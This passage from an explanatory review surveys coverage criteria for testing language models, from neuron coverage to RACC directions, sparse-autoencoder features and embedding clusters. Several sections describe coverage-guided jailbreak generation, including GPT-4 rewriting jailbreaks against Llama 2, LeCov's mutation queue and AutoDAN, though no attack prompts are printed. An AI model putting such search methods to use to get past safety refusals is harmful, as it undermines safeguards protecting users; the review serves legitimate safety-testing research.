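The table shows the increases, in percentage points, for three types of model. Decoders, such as Llama 2, write text one token at a time, as most chatbots do. Encoders, such as BERT, read a whole text and are suited to labelling it. Encoder-decoders, such as Google's T5, combine the two.

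| Criterion | Decoders: harmless / errors | Encoders: harmless / errors | Encoder-decoders: harmless / errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.75 | 1.9 / 4.1 | 2.4 / 2.6 | 2.8 / 3.0 |
| k-multisection, k = 100 | 3.8 / 4.2 | 2.8 / 2.9 | 4.2 / 4.4 |
| Boundary | 21.6 / 22.1 | 19.3 / 19.8 | 20.8 / 19.9 |
| Strong activation | 21.8 / 22.6 | 19.4 / 20.1 | 20.6 / 20.9 |
| Causality-aware | 0.1 / 0.6 | 0.7 / 1.0 | 0.5 / 0.6 |

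On decoders, boundary coverage rose by 21.6 points with harmless changes and by 22.1 with errors, so the errors accounted for at most half a point. On encoder-decoders, harmless changes raised it slightly more than errors did. Across all 33 combinations of criterion, setting and design in the full results, errors added an average of 0.23 points more than harmless changes. Ren and colleagues report this average as 0.28% in one place and 0.32% in others, but the increases they list give 0.23. Without the two versions of NLC, whose values are not percentages, the average is 0.27.

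The extra increase is tiny but probably not all chance. Ren and colleagues repeated each of the 33 comparisons on five samples and found a statistically significant difference in 16. The average also hides a larger effect on decoders, where errors raised neuron coverage at a threshold of 0.75 by more than twice as much as harmless changes did. Even this effect may not be due entirely to the errors. The two sets of texts match in size and in the kinds of change, but the attack programs may have had to change more words in each text to make the answer wrong, which would also have made those texts more unusual.

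Adding 5,000 ordinary texts might have raised boundary coverage nearly as much as adding the altered copies did. When ranges are estimated from only 5,000 texts, the formula given earlier predicts a score of about 50% for 5,000 ordinary texts and about 67% for 10,000. The original texts scored between 45% and 50%, and adding 5,000 altered copies raised this to between 62% and 70%. The formula is only a rough guide here, because altered copies are not the same as fresh texts.

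The study covers only small, old models. BERT has 110 million weights, and the largest model, a 7-billion-weight Llama from 2023, is far behind current ones. Four of the six tasks were classification, such as sorting news by subject, and the other two were translation and summarisation. The errors came from small edits to the input, so the results may not apply to invented facts or jailbreaks. Ren and colleagues saw similar patterns in BERT, T5 and Llama 2, but these models differ in design as well as size, so they are a weak basis for predicting how much larger models behave. The same method could be tried on a current open model by comparing successful jailbreaks with similar ones that the model refuses.

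### What the scores show about variety

Coverage scores respond more clearly to how varied a test suite is. Ren and colleagues compared 5,000 different texts with a suite of the same size made up of a few of those texts and many slightly altered copies of them. A third suite contained even more altered copies. They expected the varied suite to score highest and the suite with fewer copies to score lowest. Their tables mark the scores as following this order in 44 of 55 comparisons (the text gives 44 of 56, and the abstract's 26 of 33 covers only the classification tasks). The two versions of NLC followed it in only 4 of 10 comparisons. Most of the other misses came from neuron coverage at low thresholds, where the scores had saturated.

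Ren and colleagues took this test from Yuan and colleagues. Kim and colleagues object to it because altered copies can still produce varied activations in the network. They measured how far the pattern of activations in a set of copies differed from that in the full set of images. Copies of 100 randomly chosen images had a divergence of 0.00006, where 0 means identical. Copies of 100 images that the network represented similarly had a divergence of 0.011, almost 200 times as much. Whether a set of copies is less varied therefore depends on which originals the tester copies. Part of the expected order also reflects only size. If the larger set of copies contains the smaller one, a score that cannot fall when tests are added will never rank the smaller set higher.

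The test of class balance is easier to interpret because it compares two suites of the same size, so the difference between their scores cannot come from the number of texts. Ren and colleagues started with 2,500 texts from one class, then added another 2,500 from either the same class or a different one. On Llama 2, boundary coverage rose from 31.3% to 32.7% with more texts from the same class, and to 45.0% with texts from a different class. Across all models and criteria, the scores followed the expected order in 30 of 33 cases.

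Zhou and colleagues replaced 500 of their 1,500 queries with paraphrases of others in the suite. Neuron coverage in the attention outputs fell by 4.0% on average, NLC rose by 0.7%, and the number of top-k patterns hardly changed.

A tester could use coverage scores to notice that a test suite is repetitive. If the texts already have labels, counting how many belong to each class is simpler and more reliable. The scores are more useful for unlabelled texts, and Ren and colleagues suggest using them to choose which ones to label.

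### Coverage as a guide for generating tests

Even a coverage score that is only weakly related to errors might help a program find them by steering it towards inputs unlike those it has tried. Zhou and colleagues tested this on Llama 2, starting from five jailbreaks. In each of five rounds, GPT-4 rewrote each current prompt ten times, and the rewrite that raised coverage most became the prompt for the next round. They also ran a version that chose the next prompt at random. The guided version produced 32 successful jailbreaks out of 250 attempts, and the random version produced 12.

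After the first round, the guided version led the random version by 6 successes to 2. According to the description of the method, coverage affects only which prompt GPT-4 rewrites next, so it could not have influenced that round, and the early lead was probably due to chance. In the remaining rounds, the guided version had 26 successes and the random version had 10. That gap is still large, but all the prompts derive from the same five, and one lucky rewrite can lead to many related successes. Zhou and colleagues describe the experiment as preliminary.

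*LeCov* (Xie, Song and colleagues, 2024) tested coverage guidance on more tasks, using nine criteria. Four divide statistics of the attention outputs, such as mean and variance, into sections to cover. Three track which neurons become active while the model writes its answer, and two track how uncertain the model is about its next token. The program takes a prompt from a queue and changes it at random, for example by deleting a word or replacing it with a synonym. If a judge finds the answer untrue or toxic, the program records a failure. Otherwise, it returns the prompt to the queue for further changes if the prompt increased coverage.

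With this guidance, an average of 76% of the tests caused a failure in Llama 2 7B, compared with 57% for the baselines. For Vicuna, another open model, the figures were 49% and 43%. The baseline figures are averages across three methods. One returns prompts to the queue at random, and the other two are versions of AutoDAN, a program that evolves jailbreaks by repeatedly mutating and combining prompts. The comparison with the random method best isolates the effect of coverage, because the rest of the procedure is the same. On one set of factual questions for Llama 2 7B, the random method caused failures in 60% of tests, compared with 86% for the best coverage criterion.

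That criterion counts a neuron as covered if its activation passes a threshold at any point during an answer. In a separate experiment on Llama 2 7B, 1,000 prompts from a single category of questions covered 91% of the neurons, and 1,000 from all categories covered 99.6%, which leaves few uncovered neurons to guide the search. The failure rates are also uncertain, because deleting or inserting a word can change a question's meaning, and the judge may then count a reasonable answer as a failure.

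Ren and colleagues used a similar queue for classification, with 1,000 starting texts and 10,000 new ones. These are the numbers of new texts that made the model give a wrong answer:

| Method | Errors in 10,000 texts |
|---|---|
| Random changes | 1,589 |
| Guided by neuron coverage | 1,604 |
| Guided by strong activation | 1,801 |
| Guided by boundary coverage | 1,815 |
| Guided by all three | 2,045 |

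Neuron coverage alone made almost no difference. All three criteria together raised the error rate from 15.89% to 20.45%, an increase of 4.56 percentage points, or 29%. The paper's introduction gives an increase of 3.35%, which does not match these figures. On translation and summarisation, random changes lowered BLEU, a score for how closely an output matches a reference text, by 7.1%. Changes guided by all three criteria lowered it by 10.7%.

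The guided search with all three criteria took about 265 seconds for classification and over two hours for translation and summarisation. At the rate in the table, random changes would need about 12,900 texts to produce as many classification errors as the guided search found in 10,000. Ren and colleagues give no running time for random changes, so it is unclear which method finds more errors per hour.

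Another weakness of the comparison is that the guided method can edit the same text repeatedly, while the random method, as Ren and colleagues describe it, always starts from an original text. Texts with more edits are more likely to confuse a model, whether or not they were selected using coverage. This could also explain why combining three criteria worked best, since a text that raised any one of them returned to the queue and could be edited again. Xie and colleagues had a better control in this respect, because their random method also returned changed prompts to the queue. Isolating the effect of coverage would require a random method that returns them as often as the guided one does.

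## Coverage of the concepts a model represents

### Directions instead of neurons

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, so a tester can seldom infer from its activation what a prompt is about. One explanation is the superposition hypothesis, the starting point of *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026). The hypothesis is that a network can represent more concepts than its hidden state has numbers, because each concept has its own direction in the space of hidden states.

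A direction is a list of numbers, as long as the hidden state, whose squares add up to 1. Multiplying the direction and the hidden state entry by entry and adding the products gives the projection, which measures how far the hidden state extends in that direction. For the direction (0.6, 0.8), the hidden state (3, 4) has a projection of 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5. The hidden state (5, 0) has a larger first value, but its projection is only 3.

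If concepts correspond to directions, a tester can count the directions that a test suite activates. *RACC* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons to do this in safety testing. First, tracking a few dozen directions takes less computation than tracking all of a model's neurons. Second, most of what neurons encode has nothing to do with safety, so harmless prompts can raise neuron coverage simply by differing from the prompts already tested.

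### How RACC scores a test suite

RACC (Representation-Aware Coverage Criteria) starts from a calibration set of 100 harmful prompts, spread evenly over the categories of harm that the tester cares about. The program records the model's hidden state h(x) for each prompt and subtracts the average, μ. It then applies principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which the hidden states vary most, then the direction at right angles to it along which they vary most, and so on. RACC keeps the first 64 directions, v₁ to v₆₄. The activation of direction j on a test prompt x is

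f_j(x) = v_j · (h(x) − μ),

where the dot stands for the projection.

Three of the six scores treat the directions separately, adapting neuron coverage, top-k coverage and k-multisection coverage. The simplest is feature coverage, the share of directions whose activation exceeds 5 on at least one prompt in the test suite T:

feature coverage = |{j : f_j(x) > 5 for some x in T}| / 64.

The other three concern combinations of directions. Pairwise coverage is the share of the 2,016 possible pairs in which both directions exceed 2.5 on the same prompt:

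pairwise coverage = |{i < j : f_i(x) > 2.5 and f_j(x) > 2.5 for some x in T}| / 2,016.

For cluster coverage, the program first sorts the calibration prompts into 32 clusters with similar activations and finds the centre of each. The score is the share of centres that are the nearest one to some test prompt:

cluster coverage = |{m : centre m is the nearest to some x in T}| / 32.

Boundary coverage is stricter and counts a cluster only if one of its test prompts lies more than 8 units from the centre. Wei and colleagues calculate each score in four middle layers and average the results.

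Suppose there are only three directions and four clusters, with centres at (6, 3, 0), (−2, 4, 6), (0, −5, −3) and (−4, −2, −3). Prompt A is a request for help with a fraud, prompt B is the same request reworded, prompt C is a question about a weapon, and prompt D is a question about when the library opens.

| Prompt | Direction 1 | Direction 2 | Direction 3 | Nearest centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
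| A | 6.1 | 3.0 | −1.0 | first |
| B | 5.4 | 2.8 | −0.6 | first |
| C | −2.0 | 3.1 | 7.2 | second |
| D | 0.5 | −0.8 | 0.3 | third |

Prompt A covers one of three directions, one of three pairs (directions 1 and 2) and one of four clusters. Prompt B adds nothing, as it should. Prompt C adds direction 3, the pair of directions 2 and 3, and the second cluster, which raises the scores to 67%, 67% and 50%. Prompt D adds no direction or pair, but it raises cluster coverage to 75% because every prompt has a nearest centre, however far away.

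The sign of a PCA direction is arbitrary. If the program had found direction 3 pointing the opposite way, prompt C would have an activation of −7.2 and would not cover that direction. Wei and colleagues describe the activation as a magnitude, but their formula keeps the sign.

The meaning of the directions is also uncertain. The PCA uses only harmful prompts, so it finds how they differ from one another, not what separates them from harmless ones. Wei and colleagues interpret the first direction in one model as deception. Their two example prompts ask for a tutorial and a step-by-step guide, so the direction might partly represent the form of the request. Some of the highest-scoring prompts in their data also look harmless, including the one that adds the most pairs, which asks how the model protects user data from hackers.

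### How RACC responds to different kinds of prompt

Wei and colleagues tested RACC on three open models with about 7 billion weights each: Vicuna, Llama 2 and Qwen 2.5. They took harmful prompts from SorryBench, which has 44 categories of harm, and ORBench-Toxic, which has ten. They started with a base suite of harmful prompts, added an equal number of new prompts of one kind, and measured how much the scores rose. They expected successful jailbreaks to raise the scores most, other new harmful prompts to raise them less, and paraphrases and harmless instructions to hardly raise them.

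The table shows the rise in score relative to the base suite, averaged over the three models. The RACC figure is the average of its six scores, and the neuron figure is the average for five older criteria, including neuron coverage and NLC.

| Prompts added | SorryBench: RACC / neurons | ORBench: RACC / neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Successful jailbreaks | 7.67% / 9.60% | 17.89% / 12.89% |
| Other new harmful prompts | 5.82% / 8.75% | 11.02% / 7.90% |
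| Paraphrases | 1.74% / 7.77% | 6.74% / 21.65% |
| Harmless instructions | 0.76% / 21.56% | 2.68% / 43.26% |

The clearest difference is in the last row, where harmless instructions raised the neuron average more than any other kind of prompt but barely changed RACC. When harmless instructions replaced some of the harmful prompts instead, RACC fell by 4.90% on SorryBench and 9.57% on ORBench, while the neuron average rose by 16.76% and 30.35%, respectively.

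The neuron average somewhat overstates the problem. On SorryBench, neuron coverage was already between 99% and 100% and rose by only 0.56% in relative terms when harmless instructions were present. Top-k neuron coverage rose by 28%, but from about 1%, so the increase was well under one percentage point. Even so, a tester who used these criteria to choose prompts would tend to pick harmless ones.

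RACC is less reliable at detecting successful jailbreaks. On SorryBench, feature coverage rose on average by 5.01% with jailbreaks and 5.18% with other harmful prompts, although jailbreaks were expected to raise it more. The failure was larger on Vicuna, where four of the six scores rose less with jailbreaks than with other harmful prompts. On ORBench, paraphrases raised the top-k score slightly more than new harmful prompts did (15.36% against 15.19%).

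Further experiments on Vicuna varied the thresholds, the number of clusters and similar settings. Jailbreaks raised the score less than other harmful prompts did in 29 of 36 combinations of score, setting and dataset, and more in only four. Wei and colleagues write that jailbreaks had the larger effect at every setting of the scores for separate directions, which contradicts their figures. Harmless instructions still raised the scores less than new harmful prompts did in most of these combinations. The evidence that RACC can filter out harmless prompts is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it can pick out successful attacks.

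Wei and colleagues also used RACC to choose prompts. In one test, half of the candidates were paraphrases or harmless instructions. Selecting half of the batches by their contribution to RACC gave a valid ratio of 0.70 on SorryBench, compared with 0.25 for the neuron average. Random selection should give about 0.5, so the neuron average was worse than chance. In another test, 70% of the candidates were failed attacks. Selecting half of the batches found 110 successful attacks with RACC and 89 with the neuron average. This is some evidence that RACC favours effective attacks, though the paper does not compare it with random selection.

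### Whether known harms can reveal an unknown one

RACC finds the directions it counts from harms that someone thought to include in its calibration set. A score of 100% means that the test suite has activated all of those directions. If no calibration prompt involves a kind of harm that has its own direction, the total omits that direction, and the score can reach 100% without any test of that harm.

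In another experiment, Wei and colleagues calibrated RACC on two of ORBench's ten categories and compared suites of 100 harmful prompts, with each suite drawn from two categories. The average RACC score was 10% lower when only one of a suite's categories was in the calibration set than when both were, and 25% lower when neither was. Wei and colleagues present this as a strength because it shows that the score measures the concepts it is calibrated on, but it is a weakness for testers looking for unfamiliar harms, since prompts about harms missing from the calibration set score lower.

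Boundary coverage fell by 43% in the same experiment, more than any other score, even though its focus on prompts far from the known clusters might seem to make it better suited to this purpose. One possible reason is that it counts clusters rather than prompts. A hundred prompts about an unfamiliar harm may all be far from every centre but share the same nearest one, so together they add only one cluster.

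A new harm could still raise the score if it combined familiar concepts in a new way. For example, a request that mixes deception with medical advice might activate two directions that no earlier test had activated together. RACC is therefore more useful for finding neglected combinations of known harms than for finding new kinds of harm. Testers can add categories to the calibration set, but only ones they already know about.

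### Breaking a hidden state into labelled features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) offers a much longer list of concepts, which does not depend on a tester's examples of harm. It is a small neural network that rewrites a hidden state as a sum of a few directions, called features, chosen from a very large set. An encoder calculates a strength z_j for each feature, most of which are 0, and a decoder rebuilds the hidden state:

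h ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_m d_m + b,

where d_j is the direction of feature j and b is a constant. Training reduces the difference between the two sides while keeping few features active. To label a feature, developers collect the texts that activate it most and have a language model describe what they have in common.

*Qwen-Scope* (2026), by the Qwen Team, provides SAEs for seven models from the Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 families. The 8-billion-weight Qwen3 has 4,096 numbers in a hidden state, and its SAE has about 65,000 features, of which 50 or 100 can be active on each token. An uncovered feature comes with a description, so a tester can judge whether it matters and try to write a prompt for it.

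### Finding concepts that benchmarks miss

Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks*, use SAE features to look for gaps in benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Let s_{c,i} be the average activation of concept c over the tokens of question i. The coverage of the concept in benchmark B is

coverage(B, c) = Σ_i s_{c,i} / (average over all concepts c′ of Σ_i s_{c′,i}).

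A value of 1 means that the concept is as active as the average concept. Bohacek and colleagues average this value over all the benchmarks in a suite and call a concept missing if the result is below e⁻⁵, or about 0.7% of the average level. The score measures how evenly a suite covers concepts rather than how many it tests. Since the values for all concepts always average 1, adding questions about football lowers the coverage of every concept unrelated to football.

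They applied the method to Llama 3.1 8B and ten benchmarks of factual knowledge, mathematics, reasoning and social bias, using an SAE with over 45,000 labelled concepts. Together, the benchmarks missed 314 concepts entirely, including an assistant explaining why it needs more information, an assistant describing its limitations, and compliance with regulations. English Premier League football was among the ten most covered concepts.

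Individual benchmarks missed far more, with all but one missing at least 30% of the concepts. Most concepts are irrelevant to any one benchmark, however, and a judge model rated between 4.9% and 34.5% of them relevant, depending on the benchmark. Bohacek and colleagues therefore used another model to search the missing concepts for ones within a benchmark's scope. It found that AGI Eval, a collection of exam questions, did not cover the objective assessment of evidence, and that Social IQA, which tests reasoning about social situations, did not cover instructions on how someone should behave.

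Some of these gaps may come from the method, because its formula uses the text of the question, not the model's answer. A concept such as an assistant explaining its limitations may therefore appear missing even if the answers often involve it. The method also found little coverage of compilers and computer security in SWE-Bench, a benchmark of programming tasks from twelve software projects. That finding is easy to check, since none of the projects is a compiler or a security tool.

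The same features can show where a model performs badly. If m_i is the model's score on question i, from 0 to 1, its performance on concept c is the weighted average

performance(B, c) = Σ_i m_i s_{c,i} / Σ_i s_{c,i}.

If a concept has an activation of 0.6 on a question the model gets wrong and 0.2 on one it gets right, its performance is 0.2/0.8, or 25%. For Llama 3.1, concepts about politely declining requests and maintaining boundaries scored among the lowest. This does not prove that the model is bad at declining requests, since a concept may score badly simply because it is active on the hardest questions, as Bohacek and colleagues acknowledge.

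### Finding questions that repeat each other

In *Qwen-Scope*, the Qwen Team uses SAE features to find repetition within and between benchmarks. For each question, the program lists the features that are active on the last token. The benchmark's footprint F is the set of all features that appear in at least one list. If c_n is the average share of F that n randomly chosen questions cover, a benchmark of N questions has a redundancy of

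R = (c₁ + c₂ + … + c_N) / |F|.

If three questions all activate the same two features, any one of them covers the whole footprint, so R = (1 + 1 + 1)/2 = 1.5. If each question activates two features that the others don't, the footprint has six features and R = (1/3 + 2/3 + 1)/6 = 0.33.

The Qwen Team compared R with a more direct measure, based on how few questions are enough to rank 26 versions of a model in the same order as the full benchmark. Across 17 benchmarks, the rank correlation between the two measures was about 0.85. Both tend to rise with the size of a benchmark, which may partly explain the correlation. Size cannot fully explain redundancy, since SuperGPQA has 26,529 questions but relatively low redundancy, while the much smaller GSM8K has high redundancy.

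Footprints can also show whether one benchmark covers another. MATH, a set of competition problems, activates 63% of the features that GSM8K, a set of school problems, activates, while GSM8K activates only 10% of MATH's features. The Qwen Team concludes that a suite containing MATH can safely drop GSM8K. That may be reasonable for ranking models, but it is a poor rule for finding defects, because two questions that always rank models in the same order can still expose different mistakes. MATH also leaves 37% of GSM8K's features uncovered, and a shared feature means only that both benchmarks activated it at least once.

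The strongest evidence that feature coverage matters comes from research on training data. *Less is Enough* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) takes the task-relevant features that a large reference collection activates and measures what share of them a training set also activates. This share correlated at 0.95 with the model's performance after training. The result does not show that test suites with higher feature coverage find more defects, because a model learns the behaviour in its training set, whereas a test suite only reveals behaviour the model already has.

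### How reliable the features are

The features an SAE learns depend partly on chance. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same model and data, changing only the random starting weights. For SAEs with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared between runs. Retraining the SAE could therefore change a coverage score even if the model and test suite stayed the same.

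Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found more stability with a smaller SAE on GPT-2, a model from 2019. They trained 96 versions with 16,384 features each, and a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other versions on average. Most features reappeared in either nearly every version or almost none. The stable features contributed most to rebuilding the hidden state and predicting the next token, while the unstable ones were more often about spelling, punctuation or pieces of words. A tester could therefore train several SAEs and count only the features that recur, which would remove many of the least useful items from the list.

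Stable features may still leave out important concepts. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial hidden states from 3,200 known features, some common and some very rare, and tested whether four SAE designs could recover them. All four explained about 71% of the variation in the hidden states, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, and the best recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most common. Testers often most need to find rare concepts, since ordinary prompts seldom involve them.

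Convincing labels do not prove that an SAE has found the model's real concepts. Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs whose directions had to stay close to random starting values, and measured how well a language model could use a feature's label to predict which texts activate it. The restricted SAEs scored 0.87, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. Developers also have trouble telling which SAEs are better. Chanin (2026) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* that an SAE's scores on two standard quality measures could fall as it trained longer.

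Bohacek and colleagues checked how much their results depended on the SAE. When they analysed Llama with an SAE built for Gemma 2, a Google model, they found similar themes but not the same individual concepts. Randomly removing 20% of the questions hardly changed the scores. These results support using SAEs to identify possible broad gaps, which a person can confirm by reading the questions. They give much less support to an exact count such as 314, or to the conclusion that a suite with no missing features tests everything.

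### Ranking inputs by their distance from successes

*Clotho* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) identifies inputs that differ from those a model handles correctly, whereas RACC identifies prompts that resemble known harms. Testers using Clotho therefore do not have to list the possible failures. Clotho is designed for a single task with fixed instructions, such as correcting the spelling in sentences that users supply.

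The program records the hidden state at the last token of each input, two-thirds of the way through the model's layers, before the model writes an answer. It uses PCA to shorten these hidden states and fits a Gaussian mixture to those of inputs that passed. This is a probability distribution made of several bell-shaped clouds, so it can represent passing inputs that form separate groups. If p(h(x)) is the density of the distribution at the hidden state of a new input x, the input's surprise is

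surprise(x) = −log p(h(x)).

With natural logarithms, an input with a density of 0.01 has a surprise of 4.6, and one with a density of 0.0001 has a surprise of 9.2. Clotho predicts that the more surprising input is more likely to fail.

A tester starts with about ten inputs that the model handles well. In each round, the program selects ten more for a person to label as passes or failures. Five could belong to more than one of the clouds, and the other five are as far as possible from everything already labelled. The program then refits the distribution using only the passes. This continues until the labelling budget runs out. In the main experiments, the budget was 500 inputs, or 5.4% of each task's inputs on average.

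Yoon and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B, all released in 2023 or 2024. The eight tasks were:

- adding up only the odd numbers in a list
- fixing typing errors from GitHub
- repairing broken data files
- extracting the names of AI models from abstracts
- labelling parts of speech
- correcting spelling
- finding syntax errors in code
- sorting news by topic

Each task had 6,000 to 20,518 inputs with known answers. The researchers ran every input ten times and counted it as a pass if more than five answers were correct.

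Clotho's average ROC-AUC was 0.716. ROC-AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen failing input has a higher surprise than a randomly chosen passing one, so guessing would give 0.5. A simpler method, which measures distance from the centre of a single cloud, scored 0.655. About 80 of the 100 inputs that Clotho ranked highest were failures, compared with 73 for the simpler method and 39 for random selection. These counts leave out the 500 inputs people had to label first, so the advantage over random testing is smaller for a team that plans to check only a few hundred inputs in total.

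The benefit of several clouds depends on the task. When Llama added odd numbers, the inputs formed scattered groups, and Clotho found 96 failures in its top 100. Random selection found 38, and the single cloud found 29. For sorting news, the single cloud found more failures in the top 100 than Clotho on all three models. Yoon and colleagues also compared how well methods predicted the share of correct answers for each input. Clotho was best in 14 of the 24 combinations of task and model, a mixture with fixed settings and randomly chosen labels in seven, and the single cloud in three.

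Methods that examine the answers often predicted failures better than Clotho, which uses the hidden states of the inputs. On Llama, the variation between hidden states at the end of ten answers was the best predictor for six of the eight tasks. Generating those answers took days for a whole test suite, while recording the hidden states of the inputs took minutes. The two approaches identified partly different failures, so a tester could use Clotho to choose which inputs to run and then examine how much the answers vary.

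Clotho requires access to hidden states, but its rankings can also help test models that don't provide it. Yoon and colleagues ranked inputs with the three open models and tested the rankings on GPT-4o mini, Claude Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The top 100 inputs contained an average of 42.5 failures, compared with 18.7 for random selection, so some inputs seem to be hard for many models. But the rankings don't always transfer. On GPT-4o mini, the top 500 inputs in Mistral's ranking for repairing data files contained about 8 failures, fewer than the 15 expected from random selection.

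Like the jailbreak detector that Zhou and colleagues built, Clotho scores one input at a time and does not measure a suite's coverage, so its 100 top-ranked inputs could all fail for the same reason. Yoon and colleagues suggest choosing surprising inputs from near different clouds to find a wider range of failures, but have not tested this.

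## Coverage measured from the text of the prompts

All the scores described so far need white-box access, but others need only the text of the prompts and answers, so testers can use them on any model. In *Rethinking Testing for LLM Applications*, Ma, Yang and colleagues (2025) propose measuring how many regions of meaning the prompts reach, how many categories they fill, and how varied the answers are.

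### Clusters of prompts with similar meanings

An embedding model is a neural network that turns texts into vectors, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors close together. To measure embedding coverage, a tester needs a reference set, such as a year of questions from the library's users. The tester turns each question into a vector and sorts the vectors into k clusters, usually with k-means, a method that places k centres so that each vector is close to one of them. The score is the share of these clusters that the test suite reaches, as in RACC's cluster coverage, but with text embeddings instead of the tested model's hidden states.

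The score depends heavily on k. Suppose that with 10 clusters, each one corresponds to a topic, such as opening hours or room bookings, and that with 100 clusters, each topic splits into ten narrower ones. (Real clusters would not divide so neatly.) Two suites of 40 prompts could then score as follows:

| Test suite | 10 clusters | 100 clusters |
|---|---|---|
| A: one question on each of ten topics, in four wordings | 10/10 = 100% | 10/100 = 10% |
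| B: eight different questions on each of five topics | 5/10 = 50% | 40/100 = 40% |

Suite A seems twice as thorough as suite B with 10 clusters, but suite B seems four times as thorough with 100. Both results are reasonable, since suite A covers every topic and suite B has many more questions.

The number of clusters also determines how soon the score saturates. If all clusters are equally common, the saturation formula given for neurons applies with p = 1/k, so 40 randomly chosen prompts cover an average of 98.5% of 10 clusters but only 33% of 100. No suite of 40 prompts could cover more than 40% of 100 clusters.

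Researchers choose k in different ways. Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating More with Less*, set it to 6% of the number of tests, with a minimum of four, which gives 30 clusters for 500 tests. Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues (2026), in *STELLAR*, cluster the failures they find and automatically select the number that gives the best-separated clusters. They acknowledge that different thresholds might change their results.

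The embedding model determines which prompts count as similar. If its vectors mainly reflect topic, a plain question about a neighbour's loans may fall in the same cluster as an elaborate attempt to trick the assistant into revealing them, even if the assistant handles only the plain question correctly. The reference set also affects the clusters, because k-means tends to place more centres where there are more vectors. If most of the library's past questions were about opening hours, many of the 100 clusters would be subdivisions of that one topic. Subjects that no user has asked about are also missing from the score, as are harms missing from RACC's calibration set. A coverage of 70% therefore means little unless the tester also reports the embedding model, the reference set and k.

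### Grids of categories and variety in the answers

Category coverage replaces clusters with labels that people choose. If the library's testers define four tasks, three styles and three levels of difficulty, they get a grid of 4 × 3 × 3 = 36 cells. A suite with prompts in 24 of them has 67% coverage. Testers can see from an empty cell's labels what kind of prompt to add, such as a difficult question in slang about loans.

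Grids soon become too large to fill. Sorokin and colleagues give the example of eight features with five values each, which make 5⁸ = 390,625 combinations. At five seconds per test, running them all would take more than 22 days. Their grid for an in-car navigation assistant has 13 features and 11.7 million combinations. A language model usually writes the prompts, so they may also fail to match their cells. When two experts checked 50 prompts for the navigation assistant, they judged an average of 93.5% to be valid.

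One prompt per cell is also a weak test. Asgari and colleagues sorted the 500 programming tasks in SWE-bench Verified into 89 categories, using details such as the project, the length of the description and whether it included an error report. In one group of tasks from the Django project, Claude 4.5 Sonnet failed 15% of those with the shortest descriptions and 50% of those with the longest. The categories helped to locate a weakness, but a tester who ran only one task from the 15% category would have an 85% chance of seeing no failure, and the cell would still count as covered.

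Output diversity measures the answers instead of the prompts. The tester sorts the answers into n types and calculates the entropy,

H = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i,

where p_i is the share of answers of type i. Dividing H by log₂ n puts it on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose the library assistant's answers either give information, ask a question, refer the user to a librarian or refuse. If 100 answers are split equally among these four types, H is 2 and the scaled score is 1. If 97 give information and there is one of each other type, H is 0.24 and the scaled score is 0.12.

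A low score can mean that a suite keeps producing the same behaviour, but that behaviour may be correct. If all 100 prompts ask what other people have borrowed, the assistant should refuse every time, which gives an entropy of 0. A defect that made it disclose some loans would raise the score. Entropy is therefore useful for finding suites that need a closer look, but a higher value is not always better.

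### Adaptive random testing

Testers can also use the distance between prompts to decide which one to run next. Adaptive random testing, a method from ordinary software testing, assumes that inputs that cause failures tend to cluster. On that assumption, an input similar to one that has passed will probably pass too, so the next test should differ as much as possible from the earlier ones.

Yoon, Feldt and Yoo (2025), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM-Based Applications*, applied this to prompt templates, which are fixed instructions with gaps for the user's input. Their program starts with a pool of possible inputs and repeats these steps:

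1. Draw several candidates at random from the pool.
2. For each candidate c, find its distance to the closest input already tested: score(c) = min d(c, t) over all tested inputs t.
3. Run the candidate with the highest score and add it to the tested inputs.

Suppose the program has tested two inputs. A first candidate, at distances of 0.1 and 0.9 from them, has a score of 0.1. A second, at distances of 0.5 and 0.6, has a score of 0.5. The program runs the second candidate because the first is almost a repeat of an earlier test.

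The method needs a distance d between texts, and Yoon and colleagues compared several. Normalized compression distance is based on how much shorter two texts become when a program compresses them together:

NCD(x, y) = (C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))) / max(C(x), C(y)),

where C is the length after compression and xy is the two texts joined. If x and y compress to 100 and 120 bytes and the joined text to 130, the distance is 30/120 = 0.25, because the texts share much of their wording. If the joined text compresses only to 210 bytes, the distance is 0.92. The other distances use the angle between two vectors. One kind of vector counts pairs of neighbouring characters or words (2-grams), and the other comes from an embedding model called Sentence-BERT. Yoon and colleagues also tried test set diameter, which extends compression distance to a whole set and repeatedly removes the input that adds least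 to it.

They used 46 templates for tasks with known answers and tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, both from 2024. Their measure, APFD, is the average share of all failures found so far over the course of a run. It ranges from 0 to 100, and random order scores about 50. These are some of the results:

| Task | Compression distance | Sentence-BERT | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following directions | 82.6 | 48.7 | 48.3 |
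| Balancing brackets | 71.3 | 51.6 | 49.8 |
| Counting objects | 60.3 | 26.1 | 50.6 |
| Sorting descriptions by category | 51.9 | 66.6 | 50.1 |
| Logic puzzles with three objects | 35.6 | 45.5 | 49.9 |

Over all 46 tasks, compression distance raised APFD by an average of 7.24%, or about 3.6 points. Test set diameter did about as well (7.0%) but took 1,648 seconds to choose half of 1,000 inputs, compared with 67 seconds for compression distance. Neither 2-grams nor Sentence-BERT gave a statistically significant improvement over random order.

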